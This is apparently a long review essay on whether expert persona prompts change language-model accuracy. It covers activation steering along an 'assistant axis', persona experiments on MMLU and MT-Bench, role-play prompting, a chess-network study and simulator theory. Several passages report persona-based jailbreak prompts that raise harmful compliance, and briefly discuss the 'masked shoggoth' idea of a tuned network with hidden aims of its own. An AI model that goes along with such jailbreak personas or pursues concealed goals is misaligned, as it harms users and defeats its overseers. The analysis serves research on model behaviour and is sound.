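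Lu and colleagues then looked for the directions in which these vectors differ most. The main direction was very similar in the three models, with characters such as bards, ghosts and tricksters at one end and evaluators, reviewers, consultants and analysts at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme characters sit at 0 and 1, the default assistant was only 0.03 from the end with the reviewers and consultants. On each of the next nine directions it was at least 0.27 from either end. Their "assistant axis", the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all the characters, nearly matches the main direction.

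On this evidence, the network already resembles a consultant before it is told "You are a consultant," but it would have to change a lot to follow "You are a fool." The fool was one of the characters least like the assistant in both Gemma and Llama.

Ordinary professional roles also didn't displace the assistant. Lu and colleagues chose 50 characters near the assistant end, including a researcher, a debugger and a lawyer, and asked questions such as "Who are you?" The models typically took on the job and still identified themselves as AI. When Qwen was playing an economist and was asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After Lu and colleagues added a vector that moved its activations away from the assistant end, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo. An expert prompt therefore seems to give a chat-tuned model's assistant a specialty without replacing it.

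However, the axis measures resemblance to the assistant, not competence. The questions were chosen to bring out personality, such as how the character views people who take credit for others' work. Poets and hermits are far from the assistant, but they don't necessarily know less chemistry. Gemma's second direction looks closer to a scale of rigor, since it runs from amateurs, chefs and bartenders to theorists and perfectionists, and the default assistant is well inside that range. If tuning had chosen the most rigorous character, the assistant should have been nearer the theorists' end. The generalist was among the five characters most like the assistant in all three models, which makes sense for a system that answers questions on every subject.

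#### What tuning inherits from the base model

The speaker version also implies that the assistant is built from characters the base model could already produce. Lu and colleagues found the same main directions in Gemma's base version when they fed it the tuned model's answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the answers differ in the same ways, and any good model of text would probably represent the difference between a bard's writing and an analyst's.

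Lu and colleagues' other experiment on base models is more convincing. They took the assistant axis from the tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions, which then completed openings such as "My job is to". When moved toward the assistant end, the base models more often described therapists, consultants and other supportive professionals, and less often people with a religious or spiritual purpose. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant draws mainly on helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during tuning. This agrees with Marks and colleagues' Persona Selection Model.

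Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested whether assistants inherit their character from the base model by changing the base model's training. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters and added short first-person reflections, written according to a set of ethical principles, to about 10% of the training documents. Some models were trained with the reflections throughout, some only near the end, and some never. All of them then had the same chat tuning. The models trained with reflections from the beginning ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest, so the result of chat tuning depended on the characters the base model had already learned. The benefits shrank when the tuning conversations didn't match the character in the reflections.

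That result is about values, and Minder and colleagues made the link unusually easy to learn by putting before each reflection the same marker that later introduced the assistant's replies. The result is still the most direct evidence that tuning can draw on a particular character from earlier training instead of creating one from nothing. Whether a model inherits factual competence in the same way is an open question.

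#### How firmly the default holds

Lu and colleagues found that tuning ties a model only loosely to the assistant persona. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, all three models drifted away from the assistant end when the user discussed emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature, but stayed near it when the user wanted help with coding or writing. The user's latest message predicted the model's position much better than it predicted the change from the previous turn.

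In tests of factual recall, the question itself may therefore help keep the model in its default assistant state. Technical questions, requests for explanations and well-defined tasks were among the messages that kept the models in that state. A chemistry question with four options is already a strong cue for the assistant, so adding "You are an expert in chemistry" adds little.

To prevent harmful replies, Lu and colleagues also limited how far the activations could move from the assistant end. Their best settings cut harmful responses to one set of adversarial prompts by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests that included 1,400 difficult knowledge questions, and a few settings raised scores slightly. Staying close to the assistant therefore does not measurably reduce a model's knowledge, as the ceiling explanation predicts. A more demanding test would move a model away from the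 assistant in steps and measure its accuracy at each step, as Karvonen did with the skill vector in chess. Adding that vector gave his models only a few extra wins from the normal starting position, while subtracting it made them play far worse. A chat-tuned model with a ceiling should show the same asymmetry on factual questions.

### Whether tuned models simply ignore personas

Expert prompts would also fail to help if models ignored personas, even without a ceiling. The toddler results count against this explanation, as do the adversarial prompts Lu and colleagues used, which assign the model a character likely to go along with harmful requests. Their three models gave harmful responses to 65.3–88.5% of these prompts, compared with 0.5–4.5% of the same kind of request without the character.

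Tuned models also follow personas better than base models do. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* used 15 personalities, such as an extroverted person, a careless person, or someone neither agreeable nor disagreeable. GPT-4o rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. The paper divided that range into three equal bands, and its fidelity score is the share of sentences rated within the assigned personality's band. Tuning raised Llama-3-8B's score from 0.41 to 0.65 and Mistral-7B's from 0.41 to 0.58. A model whose sentences were spread evenly over the three bands would score 0.33, so the base models were hardly following the persona.

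The gap was probably larger than these scores suggest, because the test excluded sentences that revealed nothing about the trait. In answers to interview questions, 61% of the base Llama's sentences revealed something about it, compared with 95% of the tuned model's. But all the personas were personality traits, and a model can sound reliably extroverted without being able to imitate a chemist's knowledge.

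Tuned models followed some personas much better than others. When told to be conscientious, GPT-4o showed the trait in 98% or 99% of the relevant sentences in interviews, essays and social media posts. When told to be careless, it showed the trait in 68% in interviews, 31% in essays and 15% in posts. Most of the tuned models had similar trouble with traits that people don't admire, possibly because human raters had rewarded the opposite traits. This supports the speaker version, since the models still tend toward a conscientious speaker when told to be somebody else. Novice personas may also reduce accuracy less than their wording suggests, because the model drifts back toward the assistant.

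Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model Secretly Contains Personality Subnetworks*, looked for personas in the network's parameters. They showed a model examples of a persona, kept the connections that mattered most for those examples, and switched off the rest. They then tested whether the reduced network chose answers that fit the persona. In one comparison, they did this for a persona that seeks wealth, using the base and tuned versions of Llama-2-13B:

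| Method of choosing connections | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Wanda | 54.5% | 59.5% |
| Sparse | 58.5% | 59.0% |
| Wanda, contrasted with the opposite persona | 66.0% | 70.5% |
| Sparse, contrasted with the opposite persona | 64.5% | 65.0% |

Wanda and Sparse are two ways of ranking connections by importance. The tuned model scored higher each time, and Ye and colleagues infer that tuning mostly stabilizes the surface of the output and leaves the underlying differences between personas intact. The evidence for that is thin, because it comes from one trait in one model and two of the four gaps are half a point. Every score is a multiple of half a point, which suggests a test of about 200 questions, and the standard error of each score on such a test is more than three points. The comparison makes it unlikely that tuning erased the persona, but it doesn't show that tuning strengthened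 it.

In the same study, a prompt describing the wealth-seeking persona scored only 44.0% on the base model, while the best choice of connections scored 66.0%. The base model could produce the persona, but an instruction was a poor way to get it. The same may be true of "You are an expert in chemistry". If so, a base model tested only with that sentence would appear to have nothing to gain from an expert persona.

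### What the ceiling leaves unexplained

The ceiling explanation works only if base models had something to gain, and the evidence for that is weak. The expert translator prompt and the website names gave ordinary base models small gains at best. The base model in the worked example gained 19 points only because the invented numbers made experts rare and the cue strong, and neither assumption is based on measurement.

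Gains of a point or less from expert prompts on chat-tuned models fit the explanation, since the assistant in the example still had 3.3 points of room to improve. Losses are harder to explain. In Hu and colleagues' test, even the shortest expert persona lowered the MMLU score by 3.6 points, whereas a ceiling would at worst leave the score unchanged. To produce a loss of that size in the example, the word "expert" would have to shift about 12% of the total weight from experts to average authors, when it should do the opposite.

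The mixture can account for some losses if an expert in one field is a worse speaker than a generalist in other fields. An assistant that closely resembles a generalist might then lose accuracy on law questions when a prompt makes it a physicist, which would fit the losses Basil and colleagues sometimes found with mismatched experts. Mismatch can't be the whole cause, because Hu and colleagues also found losses with matched experts. For example, a coding persona lowered the score on open-ended coding tasks by 0.65 points.

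Models tuned more heavily to follow system prompts also lost more from the persona sentence, which is hard to explain if only the speaker's apparent competence matters. This suggests that the sentence does harm because complying with it changes how the model answers.

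## Whether expert prompts change style and reasoning but not knowledge

Unlike the ceiling explanation, the style explanation can account for losses as well as gains. On this view, an expert prompt changes a model's tone, the format of its answers and the length of its reasoning, but not what it knows. A new format can earn a better rating from a judge or cause a scoring program to misread the answer. Longer reasoning can help a model solve an algebra problem, but it won't supply the date of a battle if the model doesn't know it.

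If the style explanation is right, expert prompts should raise ratings of writing, where tone and layout count. On multi-step problems, they should help most when the model would otherwise answer immediately, and a farmer persona should help about as much as a mathematician persona if both make the model write out its steps. Scores on recall questions shouldn't change, provided the format of an answer doesn't affect how it is scored.

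### Twelve personas at three lengths

Hu and colleagues measured writing, recall and refusals on the same six models. Three were ordinary chat-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), one was the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and two were reasoning-distilled models, meaning small models trained to imitate the worked solutions of a larger reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1.

Eight of the twelve personas were experts in the eight categories of MT-Bench, such as writing, coding and mathematics. The other four described a way of behaving: a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant. Each persona had prompts of about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician prompt was "You are a mathematician." The longest described a rigorous mathematician who double-checks every operation and watches for sign errors.

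The fall in MMLU accuracy from a starting score of 71.6% almost certainly comes from Qwen2.5-7B alone. That starting score can't be an average over the six models, because four of the others scored between 52.6% and 68.4% without a persona. Results for five of the models show how much the effect varied. Each cell gives the score without a persona and then with a matching one:

| Model | MMLU accuracy, % | Judged quality, 1–10 | Harmful requests refused, % |
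|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 → 69.0 | 7.56 → 7.53 | 60.3 → 67.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 → 58.4 | 8.74 → 7.16 | 85.5 → 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 → 46.3 | 7.23 → 7.46 | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1 → 50.5 | 6.51 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6 → 34.4 | 6.78 → 6.73 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

The refusal results fit the style explanation best. On JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, the long safety monitor persona raised refusals from 53.2% to 70.9%, or 14 more of the 79 prompts. The five-token version added seven. The long persona tells the model to keep firm boundaries against harmful content, so it works as an instruction to refuse and contains little of a safety expert's knowledge. The test sets contain only risky requests, so they don't measure whether the persona also makes a model refuse harmless ones.

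The evidence on writing quality is weaker than the headline claim. Long personas raised the score by 0.65 points for extracting information and 0.60 for science and technology, and lowered it by 0.65 for coding. But each category has only ten questions, and the standard error of a category score was often at least half a point. For Qwen2.5-7B, the gains and losses cancelled out. On Mistral-7B, matching personas lowered the score in all eight categories, and the mathematics score fell from 9.05 to 6.10. In one example, Mistral correctly gave 35/36 as the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, but with a mathematician persona it counted nine outcomes and got the answer wrong.

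The judge is also a language model, Qwen3-32B, which rates each answer from 1 to 10. When Hu and colleagues had models grade their own answers, Mistral's ratings favoured the mathematician persona's answers to 68 of 100 queries, even though the independent judge scored that persona much lower on mathematics. They concluded that Mistral was rewarding longer answers, including wrong ones. The independent judge was apparently less prone to this bias, but it also rated answers one at a time, so a similar bias could account for part of the gains in extraction and science.

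### The loss on recall questions

In the MMLU test, Hu and colleagues gave each model five solved examples and a question, then compared the probabilities it assigned to A, B, C and D as the next token. The model wrote nothing, so tone, layout and reasoning couldn't affect the score. Accuracy still fell with the persona on all five models in the table. The persona must therefore have changed which letter was most probable, which a strict version of the style explanation doesn't predict.

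Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode, which interferes with recalling facts from its original training. They note that longer personas do more damage, as this explanation would predict. But this is a conjecture, since the study neither measures such a mode nor shows that it competes with recall.

Their own results raise doubts about it. They had no expert for MMLU's social science subjects or for the mixed group called "other", so they used the helpful assistant persona as a stand-in. On Qwen2.5-7B, the science and humanities scores were exactly the same with the matching expert as without one, at 68.3% and 63.6%. The whole loss came from the two groups with the stand-in, where scores fell from 82.7% to 78.1% and from 76.4% to 70.7%. In that comparison, a description of a helpful assistant did the damage. (Elsewhere in the paper, they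 write that accuracy fell in all four groups, so the account is not consistent.)

With the helpful persona, Llama-3.1-8B's score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, slightly below chance, but its score on the "other" subjects fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. If the persona had weakened recall in general, the two scores should have fallen by more similar amounts.

The cause may be a mismatch between the persona and the scoring method. The persona may lead a chat-tuned model to answer in a full sentence, such as "The correct answer is B", which gives most of the probability for the first word to "The". The small probabilities left for the four letters could then be a poor guide to the model's full answer, and some of the probability for "A" may come from sentences that begin with the word "A". Researchers could check this by counting how often the model picked each letter and by grading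 full written answers to the same questions.

The persona's expertise explains little of the drop in score. Mistral-7B averaged 58.4% on MMLU across all twelve personas, the same as with the matching ones. The average persona scored 2.1 points lower than the matching one on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.8 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. The drop seems to come from including any persona description.

### Keeping the style without the prompt

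Hu and colleagues also built PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling), designed to keep the benefits of personas without the losses. The model first writes queries that suit each persona, then answers each query with and without the persona. It compares the two answers twice, once in each order, and keeps the persona's answer only if it wins both times. The researchers then train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to produce the winning answers when the prompt contains no persona. A small classifier, the gate, decides for each query whether to use the adapter.

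On Qwen2.5-7B, PRISM raised judged quality from 7.56 to 7.76 and refusals from 60.3% to 63.7%, while MMLU accuracy stayed at 71.7%. The gate used the adapter on 73–78% of the safety prompts but on only about 6% of MMLU questions, so the MMLU score stayed the same mostly because the original model was still answering.

All the training answers came from the model itself, so the adapter had no source of new facts. Any improvement came from behaviour that the model could already produce when given a persona. That fits the style explanation, but it fits equally well with personas sometimes bringing out stored knowledge that the model doesn't use by default.

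### Models that had learned to reason at length

On the two reasoning-distilled models, all twelve personas raised judged quality in reasoning, coding and science. These are the averages over the two models:

| Category | No persona | Average of all twelve personas | Matching persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| Science and technology | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |

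Any persona, including the critic and the storyteller, produces most of the gain. The matching expert adds 0.2 to 0.3 points in two categories and does slightly worse than the average in the third. All these differences are small compared with the noise, so the expertise in the prompt hardly mattered.

Hu and colleagues point out that these models learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1 mostly from reasoning, code and science material. They think the models picked up a habit of reasoning at length from it, and that any long, structured text at the start of a prompt triggers that habit. This is plausible, but they didn't test a long text without a persona, such as a paragraph about gardening, which would be a good control.

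The safety monitor had no effect on these two models, which refused almost nothing under any persona. Their distillation data contained no safety examples, and Hu and colleagues believe that this training removed their tendency to refuse. If so, a persona can only strengthen a tendency the model already has.

In 2025, Anthropic's prompting guide promised that giving a model a role would produce a more suitable tone, closer focus on the task, and higher accuracy on complex work such as legal analysis. OpenAI's guide that year recommended starting the system-level instructions with the assistant's identity, meaning its purpose, communication style and goals. There is reasonably good evidence that roles affect tone and behaviour, but the evidence for an effect on accuracy depends heavily on whether the task calls for reasoning.

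### Roles as a trigger for reasoning

Most of the evidence that roles improve accuracy comes from tasks with several steps. Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested role prompts with ChatGPT on twelve such tasks. They set up the role in a short dialogue before asking the question. For mathematics, the user told ChatGPT that it was an excellent teacher and the user was its student. The next turn was a reply accepting the role, which the researchers had chosen from several that ChatGPT wrote.

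Role prompts beat the plain question on ten of the twelve tasks and roughly tied on the other two. The researchers also compared them with adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. These are some of the accuracy scores, in percent:

| Task | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 23.8 | 53.2 | 84.2 |
| Following coin flips | 55.2 | 98.8 | 89.4 |
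| Following swapped objects | 38.7 | 73.5 | 67.7 |
| AQuA (algebra, multiple choice) | 53.5 | 53.9 | 63.8 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 76.0 | 79.6 | 78.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.5 | 68.8 | 77.2 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 66.0 | 65.8 | 67.0 |

On the first three tasks, ChatGPT didn't reason in steps unless something prompted it to. Asked to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", it immediately wrote "saznln". When told to act as a teacher, it went through the names one by one and correctly got "sann". The average gain was 41 points on these three tasks and about 3 points on the other nine, where ChatGPT already wrote out its steps.

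Kong and colleagues conclude that a role implicitly triggers step-by-step reasoning, often more effectively than asking for steps directly. The pattern is good evidence for the first claim, that a role triggers reasoning. It also suggests why the benefit would shrink over time, because developers now train models to reason before they answer, so a trigger adds little.

#### Police officers and farmers

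The mathematician role helped ChatGPT little or no more than unrelated roles did. On AQuA, ChatGPT scored 60.2% as a mathematician and 59.8% as either a police officer or a farmer, a difference of one question out of 254. All three roles beat the 53.5% it scored when asked the plain question. On SVAMP, another arithmetic test, the mathematician and the police officer tied at 82.3%. The mathematics teacher did best on both tests, with 63.8% on AQuA and 83.8% on SVAMP.

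ChatGPT did much worse in roles that implied incompetence. As a "math rookie", it scored 45.3% on AQuA, 8.2 points lower than with the plain question. But the prompt described it as always making mistakes in mathematics, and the reply that accepted the role included a warning to expect some. ChatGPT was following the prompt, as was the model that described cars badly when given a toddler persona.

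The wording of the prompts may also account for some of the gain. On the last-letters task, the teacher prompt scored 60.8% without a reply from ChatGPT, 74.2% with a generic reply, and 84.2% with a reply that described the task again. Kong and colleagues credit the improvement to deeper immersion in the role. They ruled out length as the cause because longer generic replies scored no more than 75.6%. But describing the task twice may simply have made it clearer, as a plain prompt did for GPT-3's translations. The researchers could have tested this by restating the task without a role.

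### A gain of 44 points

Khan and colleagues report their largest gain from combined prompts, 44 points, for Gemma3-12B on AQuA, where guessing among five answer options scores 20%. The model scored 20.9% with the plain question, 23.2% with "Let's think step by step", and 67.3% when prompted as an expert software developer. The developer prompt was the best of six role prompts, but even the worst scored 48.4%, so choosing the best doesn't explain the gain.

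Gemma3-12B's baseline score on AQuA was probably low because the scoring program didn't recognise many of its answers. The model solved 86.2% of GSM8K's arithmetic problems without any role, and the older, smaller Gemma2-9B scored 54.7% on AQuA with the plain question, so Gemma3-12B is unlikely to have been guessing.

The program took the first capital letter from A to E as the answer, so it would record A every time for a model that works through the options in order before choosing one. If the right answers are spread evenly over the five options, that model scores about 20% however good its algebra is. A prompt that makes the model state its conclusion first could raise the score greatly without improving its algebra. Khan and colleagues didn't analyse the replies closely, so it isn't certain that this happened.

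#### Changing the format or the test

The same model's results on other tests fit this suspicion. On OpenBookQA's science questions, the role prompt lowered Gemma3-12B's score from 85.4% to 51.4%. Gemma2-9B's scores on these questions help to separate the role from the instruction to reason:

| Prompt | Gemma2-9B on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 88.6% |
| Role only | 88.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" only | 47.6% |
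| Role and step-by-step instruction | 36.8% |

The role alone made no difference, so the step-by-step wording caused the collapse. Reasoning longer about school science might occasionally lead a small model to a wrong answer, but it probably wouldn't lower its score by 40 points. A simpler explanation is that the program misread the model's long replies.

The MATH dataset contains competition problems, and Khan and colleagues told the models to answer them in a specified format. Gemma3-12B averaged 54.2% over the seven topics with the plain question and 54.5% with the best role prompt, gaining in some topics and losing in others. MATH questions don't have lettered options, so the comparison with AQuA isn't exact. But if the role's 44-point gain on AQuA had come from better algebra, the role should have added more than half a point on MATH's algebra questions, where the score went from 86.1%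 to 86.6%.

Some other scores are too low to reflect ability. Gemma2-9B got 3.9% on AQuA with a poet persona, far less than guessing would earn. Qwen2.5-14B scored 87.3% on GSM8K as a mathematician and 0.6% as a physicist, with the role in the same position. A physicist persona can't have removed the model's ability to do arithmetic, so either the scoring program failed to find the answers or something else went wrong in that run.

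#### The literacy specialist's algebra

Even where roles did help, the gains don't follow expertise. Khan and colleagues ran all eight of their roles on three small OpenAI models. These are the AQuA scores, in percent, with the role in front of the question:

| Model | Plain question | Mathematician | Literacy specialist | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3 | 68.5 | 78.7 | 76.0 |
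| GPT-4.1-mini | 83.1 | 79.5 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 76.0 | 65.7 | 71.7 | 78.0 |

The literacy specialist beat the mathematician by 6 to 10 points on every model, and so did the physician. The mathematician was the worst of the eight roles on GPT-4o-mini and the second worst on the other models. If the prompt worked by making an expert's answer more likely, the mathematician should have beaten both. The mathematician may have used notation that the program read badly, or skipped steps that the other roles spelled out.

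Khan and colleagues nevertheless recommend roles that suit the task, because across all their models the mathematician was the role that most often beat the baselines on arithmetic. But they tested most of the open models with only two roles each, and the models themselves usually chose the mathematician for arithmetic, so that role had more chances to win.

On TriviaQA, the word "expert" had only a modest effect. Removing it from the prompt lowered the score by 0 to 1.8% on five of six models, and by 7.2% on GPT-4.1-nano. Replacing it with "amateur" lowered the scores by 1.0 to 3.8%. The baseline was the prompt that had done best for each model, so almost any change of wording would tend to appear to lower the score.

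### Chess at a low rating

According to the style explanation, a persona leaves a model's knowledge intact even when its answers get worse. Testing this requires measuring knowledge apart from the answers, which is hard for most subjects. It is easier in chess, because a program can determine exactly whether a queen is under attack and which move is best.

*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender et al., 2026) studies Maia-2, a network trained to predict the moves of human chess players, including their mistakes, from the position and the players' ratings. The researchers collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given low ratings and finds the best move when given high ones. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the player's estimated chance of winning by more than ten percentage points.

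They then listed 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, and trained probes to detect each one from the network's activations. If a low rating made Maia-2 represent the board less accurately, the probes should have failed more often at low ratings. But their average accuracy stayed at about 96% from the lowest rating to the highest. Probes from one rating also worked at others, so the network stored the concepts in much the same form across ratings.

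#### Recovering the best move

The probes show that the information is present but not that it could produce a good move. Jiao and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the first, they froze the whole network except the output layer, which turns the final activations into a choice of move, and retrained that layer to pick the best move. They did this separately for each of 71 concepts. In the second, they left the parameters alone and strengthened the internal features most closely associated with a concept, with randomly chosen features as a control. These are the percentages of test positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move:

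| Rating given to Maia-2 | No change | Random features strengthened | Concept features strengthened | Output layer retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4 | 16.3 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.2 |

Retraining didn't make the layer better at chess in general. A layer retrained on positions about one concept did worse than the original, on average, on positions about other concepts at ratings of 1200 and above. Jiao and colleagues also retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating. It then chose the best move 80.0% of the time at the lowest ratings, though it had never trained on activations from those ratings. The information needed for a strong move must already have been in those activations, in a form the same layer could read.

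These results are strong evidence that a low rating changes how Maia-2 uses what it represents, but they don't show that it represents everything equally well at all ratings. The researchers included only positions in which Maia-2 finds the best move when given a high rating, so it already had the ability needed for each one. Their concepts also describe only the current position. Weak players may fail mainly at seeing several moves ahead, which the researchers didn't measure.

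#### Why chat models may differ

A chat-tuned model gets its persona from words in the prompt, while Maia-2 gets a rating through a separate input that affects every block of the network. Maia-2 learned from human games how its moves should change with the rating. Chat models get no comparable training on millions of answers from people such as toddlers, sorted by how much each person knew. Jiao and colleagues say their results don't establish that language models work the same way.

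Maia-2 can work out from the board position that a queen is under attack. A recall question, such as one about a compound's boiling point, doesn't contain the answer, so the network has to retrieve it from its parameters. A persona could interfere with that retrieval, and then the activations would contain no correct answer for a retrained output layer to recover.

A similar experiment on a chat-tuned model could distinguish the two cases. Researchers would train a probe to identify the correct option on factual questions asked without a persona, then apply it while the model answers as a toddler or an expert. If the written answers got worse but the probe stayed accurate, the persona would be changing only how the model uses its knowledge. If the probe also failed, the persona would be disrupting recall, as Hu and colleagues suspect it does on MMLU.

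## What the results imply for simulator theories of language models

Simulator theory explains why adding an expert to a prompt made sense. If a language model continues a text as the implied author would, a better author should mean better answers. Chat-tuned models mostly don't answer better when a prompt calls them experts. Whether this means they have stopped simulating anyone depends on the version of the theory, because the versions differ in what they imply about tuned models.

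### Versions of the theory

The theory takes its name from *Simulators*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer janus published in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, janus was responding to AI safety writers of the 2010s, who had compared several designs for an advanced AI: one that pursues a goal unaided, a "genie" that follows orders, and an "oracle" that answers questions. Janus argued that GPT fits none of these designs and is more like the laws of physics, which govern chess players and falling rocks alike without favoring either player. GPT can likewise produce a character with one goal, a character with the opposite goal, or a weather report with no character in it.

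On this account, the network's ability limits how competent a character can be, and the prompt determines how much of that ability the character shows. An expert prompt should bring the character closer to the limit.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Shanahan and colleagues, applies the idea to chat-tuned models such as ChatGPT. It compares them to a player in the game of twenty questions, who thinks of an object while somebody else tries to guess it. A person would choose an object and stick with it. ChatGPT doesn't choose one, and only gives answers that agree with its earlier answers, each of which rules out some objects. In the same way, the model never commits to a single character, but keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far. (Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that it stores a list of them.)

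This is close to the author mixture, and it shows how an expert prompt could be redundant. Telling the model "You are a chemist" is like answering one more question, because it rules out characters who know no chemistry. If the conversation or the model's tuning has already ruled them out, the prompt changes nothing.

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) describes language models as "role play all the way down", with no self behind the characters as there is when a person plays many parts. If so, an expert prompt can only replace the assistant persona with another character, because there is no better-informed self behind the persona to reach.

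Some versions of the theory define a character so broadly that expert prompts can hardly test them. *Role-Play Zero-Shot Prompting with Large Language Models for Open-Domain Human-Machine Conversation* (2024) describes role prompts as a way to make a model favour suitable "simulacra". Its definition of a simulacrum includes writing style, language and way of processing information as well as personal background. By that definition, the labels "French:" and "English:" also selected a simulacrum when they got GPT-3 to translate, although they mentioned no translator. Any prompt that changes the output would then count as evidence for the theory.

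In the more specific Persona Selection Model of Marks and colleagues, a base model learns a distribution over personas, including guesses about what an AI assistant would be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Chat tuning then provides evidence about which guess is right. Each training example gives more weight to personas likely to write its reply and less to the others. The result is still a distribution, so a prompt can shift it further. To predict an AI assistant's behaviour, Marks and colleagues recommend asking what the resulting character would do.

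Marks and colleagues acknowledge that tuning can teach new abilities, such as Anthropic's format for calling software tools, which no character in the original training text knew how to use. They add that the network can simulate the assistant badly, and compare this with a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. The writer may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known any better. Marks and colleagues attribute odd errors, such as rating 9.11 above 9.9, to the network's own limits. An expert prompt could be expected to correct only mistakes that belong to the character.

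### The case that assistants no longer simulate

The opposing view is that tuning can produce a network with aims of its own, which merely plays the assistant. Marks and colleagues call this the "masked shoggoth" view, after an alien creature behind a mask. They don't accept it, but they set out some of the best reasons for taking it seriously. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any text to imitate. Programs have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from a random starting point, with no human games to learn from and so no author to simulate. Developers now use far more reinforcement learning in chat tuning than they did for InstructGPT, so a critic can reasonably ask whether "simulator" is still a useful description of a network after that much training for reward.

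The critic's case is stronger if tuning teaches new skills than if it only brings out skills the base model already had. Marks and colleagues cite evidence on both sides. In one experiment, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their original training text. In another, small models tuned on difficult chess puzzles seemed to acquire new abilities. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that tuning only updates a text predictor on new evidence.

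Their own observations of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, are also mixed. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting. It continued the text as if it came from a data file for a programming notebook, much as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. So the model still predicts text after chat tuning, at least outside conversations.

In the other test, a user's message said a coin flip would decide the task, with heads meaning a problem about dice and tails meaning a request for help with a mass poisoning. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the message, the base version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The user flips the coin, so a faithful simulation of the user would not favour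 heads. Tuning has therefore affected what the model writes in somebody else's voice. The answer version of the ceiling explanation needs an effect of this kind, though this one involves the assistant's preferences rather than what each character knows.

### Three readings of the expert-prompt results

Zhang, You and colleagues (2026), in *R2A*, offer a formula that helps to separate the possible effects of tuning. Written as a sum instead of their integral, it is

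P(reply | task, prompt) = Σ_z q(z | task, prompt) × P(reply | task, z)

Here z is the persona the model adopts for the task. The factor q, which they call selection, is the probability of adopting that persona given the prompt. The other factor, realization, is the probability that the persona would produce this reply. The formula is the author mixture with personas in place of authors. The prompt's persona description appears only in the selection factor.

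In the speaker version of the ceiling explanation, chat tuning changed which character the model simulates, putting nearly all the weight on a single competent one. In the answer version, tuning changed how the model produces any character's answers, so what it knows no longer depends on who is speaking. According to the task-location reading, users' prompts helped GPT-3 because they made the task clear. A chat-tuned model already understands a plain request, so on this reading the contrast between old and new results is little evidence about simulation. This reading is compatible with either version of the ceiling explanation.

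The table gives each reading's prediction for five cases, with a note on whether the evidence fits it.

| Case | Speaker version | Answer version | Task location | What tests found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prompt, base model | Gain over an equally clear prompt (not shown) | Gain over an equally clear prompt (not shown) | No such gain (fits, on one task) | +3.0 and −0.4 BLEU points |
| Expert prompt, tuned model | Small gain at most (fits) | No gain (fits) | No gain (fits) | Mostly no significant change |
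| Novice prompt, tuned model | Loss, large for a toddler (fits) | No loss (conflicts) | No loss unless the prompt changes the task (unclear) | Often lower accuracy |
| Mismatched expert, tuned model | Small loss (fits on recall) | No loss (slight conflict) | No loss (slight conflict) | About 0.4 points below a matched expert |
| Longer expert description, tuned model | No loss, perhaps a small gain (conflicts) | No loss (conflicts) | No loss (conflicts) | 68.0% with a short persona, 66.3% with a long one |

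Researchers have tested expert prompts most often on tuned models, where all three readings predict about the same result. Tests on base models would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have published one that compares an expert prompt with an equally clear prompt on recall questions.

The speaker version best explains the results on novice prompts. Supporters of the answer version can reply that a model told to answer as a toddler is only following the prompt, and may still be able to give the right answer.

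Mismatched experts avoid most of this problem, since telling the model to act as a physicist isn't an instruction to answer law questions wrongly. Matched experts scored 0.4 points higher than mismatched ones, which is in the direction the speaker version predicts but too small to be strong evidence. The pattern didn't hold on algebra, where a literacy specialist beat a mathematician.

The results for longer persona descriptions are a problem for every reading. A 150-token description of a rigorous expert is better evidence of a rigorous author than the words "You are a mathematician", so under the speaker version it should do at least as well. Hu and colleagues found that it did worse. On one of their models, the whole decline came from subjects where the persona was just a helpful assistant, which is the character the model plays anyway. A prompt that only selects a character should have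 made no difference there. The formula therefore leaves something out, perhaps the way a persona description changes the form of the reply.

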